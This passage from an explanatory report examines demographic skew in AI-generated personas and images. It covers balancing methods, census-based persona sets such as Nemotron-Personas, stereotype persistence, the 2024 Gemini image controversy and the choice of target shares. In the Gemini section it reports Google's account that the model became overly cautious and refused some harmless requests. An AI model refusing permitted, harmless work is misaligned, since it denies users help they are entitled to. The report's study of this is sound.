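The results for race were weaker. The target was an equal share for each of five groups. The total variation distance from that target fell from about 0.80 to 0.28, which means that more than a quarter of the answers would still have had to change to match it.

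These answers were short and stated the attribute directly. When the researchers asked for a story about a day in the life of someone with a given job, the method had almost no effect on gender. Qwen2.5-7B's stories about American occupations were 38 points from an even gender split both before and after training. The training did make the tone of the stories more balanced. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between jobs and gender become harder to override as the text gets longer. The method therefore works much better for forms with a gender field than for fiction, where users seldom specify a gender.

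As described earlier, Skobelev and colleagues brought variety close to the human level by fine-tuning on human survey answers, but they did not measure who appeared in the output.

### Drawing attributes from census tables

Another approach uses software, rather than the language model, to choose attributes such as a person's age, sex, location and occupation. The software draws them from population statistics, and the model then writes a description to fit. Apart from random variation, the drawn attributes occur in the same proportions as in the statistics, however skewed the model's own defaults are.

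The chip company NVIDIA uses this approach on a large scale. *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) drew on US Census data and academic research on names and personality traits. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) expanded the American set to 6 million personas and compared them with Census distributions. Meyer and Corneil report in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that the collection later reached roughly 53 million personas in seven countries, and that NVIDIA uses them to train its language models. Any stereotypes left in the descriptions could therefore reach those models.

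Matching each table separately doesn't guarantee the right combinations of attributes. In the United States, 20.3% of software developers are women and 39.8% are Asian. If a program draws sex and race independently, about 8.1% of the developer personas it generates will be Asian women, whatever the real figure is. Matching the real figure requires a table that covers both attributes together, and the more attributes a persona has, the less likely such a table is to exist. NVIDIA acknowledges that the Japanese version is limited by the available data and by the need to keep its statistical model reasonably simple.

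The language model also fills in whatever the tables don't specify. *The Personality Trap* (2026) fixed personality scores instead of demographics and let models supply the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 88% of its ordinary personas women, and 98% when neuroticism was at its maximum. When psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and disregard for convention, was at its maximum, 97% of the personas were non-binary and fewer than 1% were women. A dataset that specified personality but not gender would inherit these associations.

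Specifying more attributes doesn't ensure that the model uses all of them. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) gave models two identity features and compared their survey answers with those for one feature. Across five model families and several ways of asking, the answers mainly reflected a single feature in 75% to 83% of the comparisons. The persona of an older Black woman might therefore answer much as any older person would.

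A set of generated personas can have the right demographics and still consist of stereotypes. Researchers can use census data to set the correct number of Hispanic women, but the model may still give each of them an abuela and a love of salsa, the kind of vocabulary that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* even suggests that matching personas to real survey participants slightly increased stereotyping, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

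Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, found that NVIDIA's personas also gave less varied answers than personas designed for variety. An automated search rewrote a persona-generating program over 500 rounds and kept the versions whose personas gave the widest range of questionnaire answers. On ten new questionnaires, personas from the resulting programs gave more varied answers than a random sample of NVIDIA's on all six measures. The comparison favoured the new programs because they received each questionnaire's topic and the traits it measured before creating their personas, while NVIDIA's personas had been written for general use. The comparison also measured attitudes rather than demographic shares.

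### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. The company paused the generation of people within three weeks, after complaints about images such as those showing Nazi soldiers as people of colour. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

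Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Google gave. Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

A general request such as "a teacher" does not specify race or gender. A request for German soldiers in 1943 largely determines both through its historical setting, and other requests may state them directly. 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* quotes Google's examples of specific requests, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". Google said it did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group or to create inaccurate historical images.

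According to Michigan Public (2024), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes including better testing before launches. Google's account explains the failure but doesn't measure how often it happened, and it covers only images. The text personas that van der Linden and colleagues later collected from Gemini 2.5 reversed the majority gender in some jobs, but that doesn't show that the same kind of adjustment caused the reversal.

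### Which shares to aim for

Methods that can match a target demographic distribution don't determine what that target should be. The case for correcting a shift in demographic proportions depends on which target is chosen, but extreme concentration is a problem under any plausible target, since none would make a hundred generated software developers all the same man.

The best argument for matching actual demographic shares is accuracy. A company that tests a product on invented users, or a researcher who uses them to stand in for the public, will draw wrong conclusions if the invented population doesn't resemble the real one. Jiang and colleagues mention medical diagnostics as another use that needs accurate statistics. AlDahoul and colleagues showed that images can also change what people believe about who does a job, so a set that matches the workforce is less likely to mislead. Outsiders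 can also check the result against published statistics, which a developer can't adjust to suit itself.

However, the actual share sometimes depends on which jobs a label covers. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 46% as the share of women among cleaners, a weighted average of about 29% for janitors and building cleaners and 89% for maids and housekeepers. A model that depicted only janitors for "cleaner" could match the real share of women among janitors and still appear 17 points short. The earlier objection about copying past discrimination also applies here.

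Supporters of equal shares can answer that a user who asks for "a scientist" is not asking for a statistic. They can add that pictures in schoolbooks suggest to children who could become a scientist, and that no group should have to wait for the workforce to change before it appears in them. Equal shares also avoid having to choose a country's workforce when the user hasn't mentioned a country. Official figures would be a particularly poor guide for some prompts. Nizam and Davis used equal shares of skin tones for "a person suspected of a crime" because arrest records partly reflect how the police operate.

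Equal shares are a less suitable target for ethnicity than for gender. Jiang and colleagues used five racial categories, so equal shares would make Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders a fifth of the people generated for every occupation, although they are well under 1% of the American population.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that, for some purposes, covering the full range of people matters more than matching each group's real share. Someone testing a health app needs to include the rare users for whom it might fail, but a representative sample of 25 people would probably contain none of them. Researchers can later resample a population built for coverage to match real shares. Without that step, the population cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of person is.

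The case for varying the target by context is that a labour-market simulation, a schoolbook and a picture of a medieval court are all legitimate uses that need different mixes of people. A single rule will fail at least one of them, as Google's did. Nizam and Davis therefore let the user choose equal, statistics-based or custom demographic shares, and their system records the choice so that others can question it. They don't claim that any one target is correct.

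The system gets the relevant statistics from a language model, which may be wrong, and a user could choose shares that exclude a group entirely. It also relies on users to specify a distribution, which someone who types "a doctor" and takes the first picture will rarely do, so the developer still has to choose a default.
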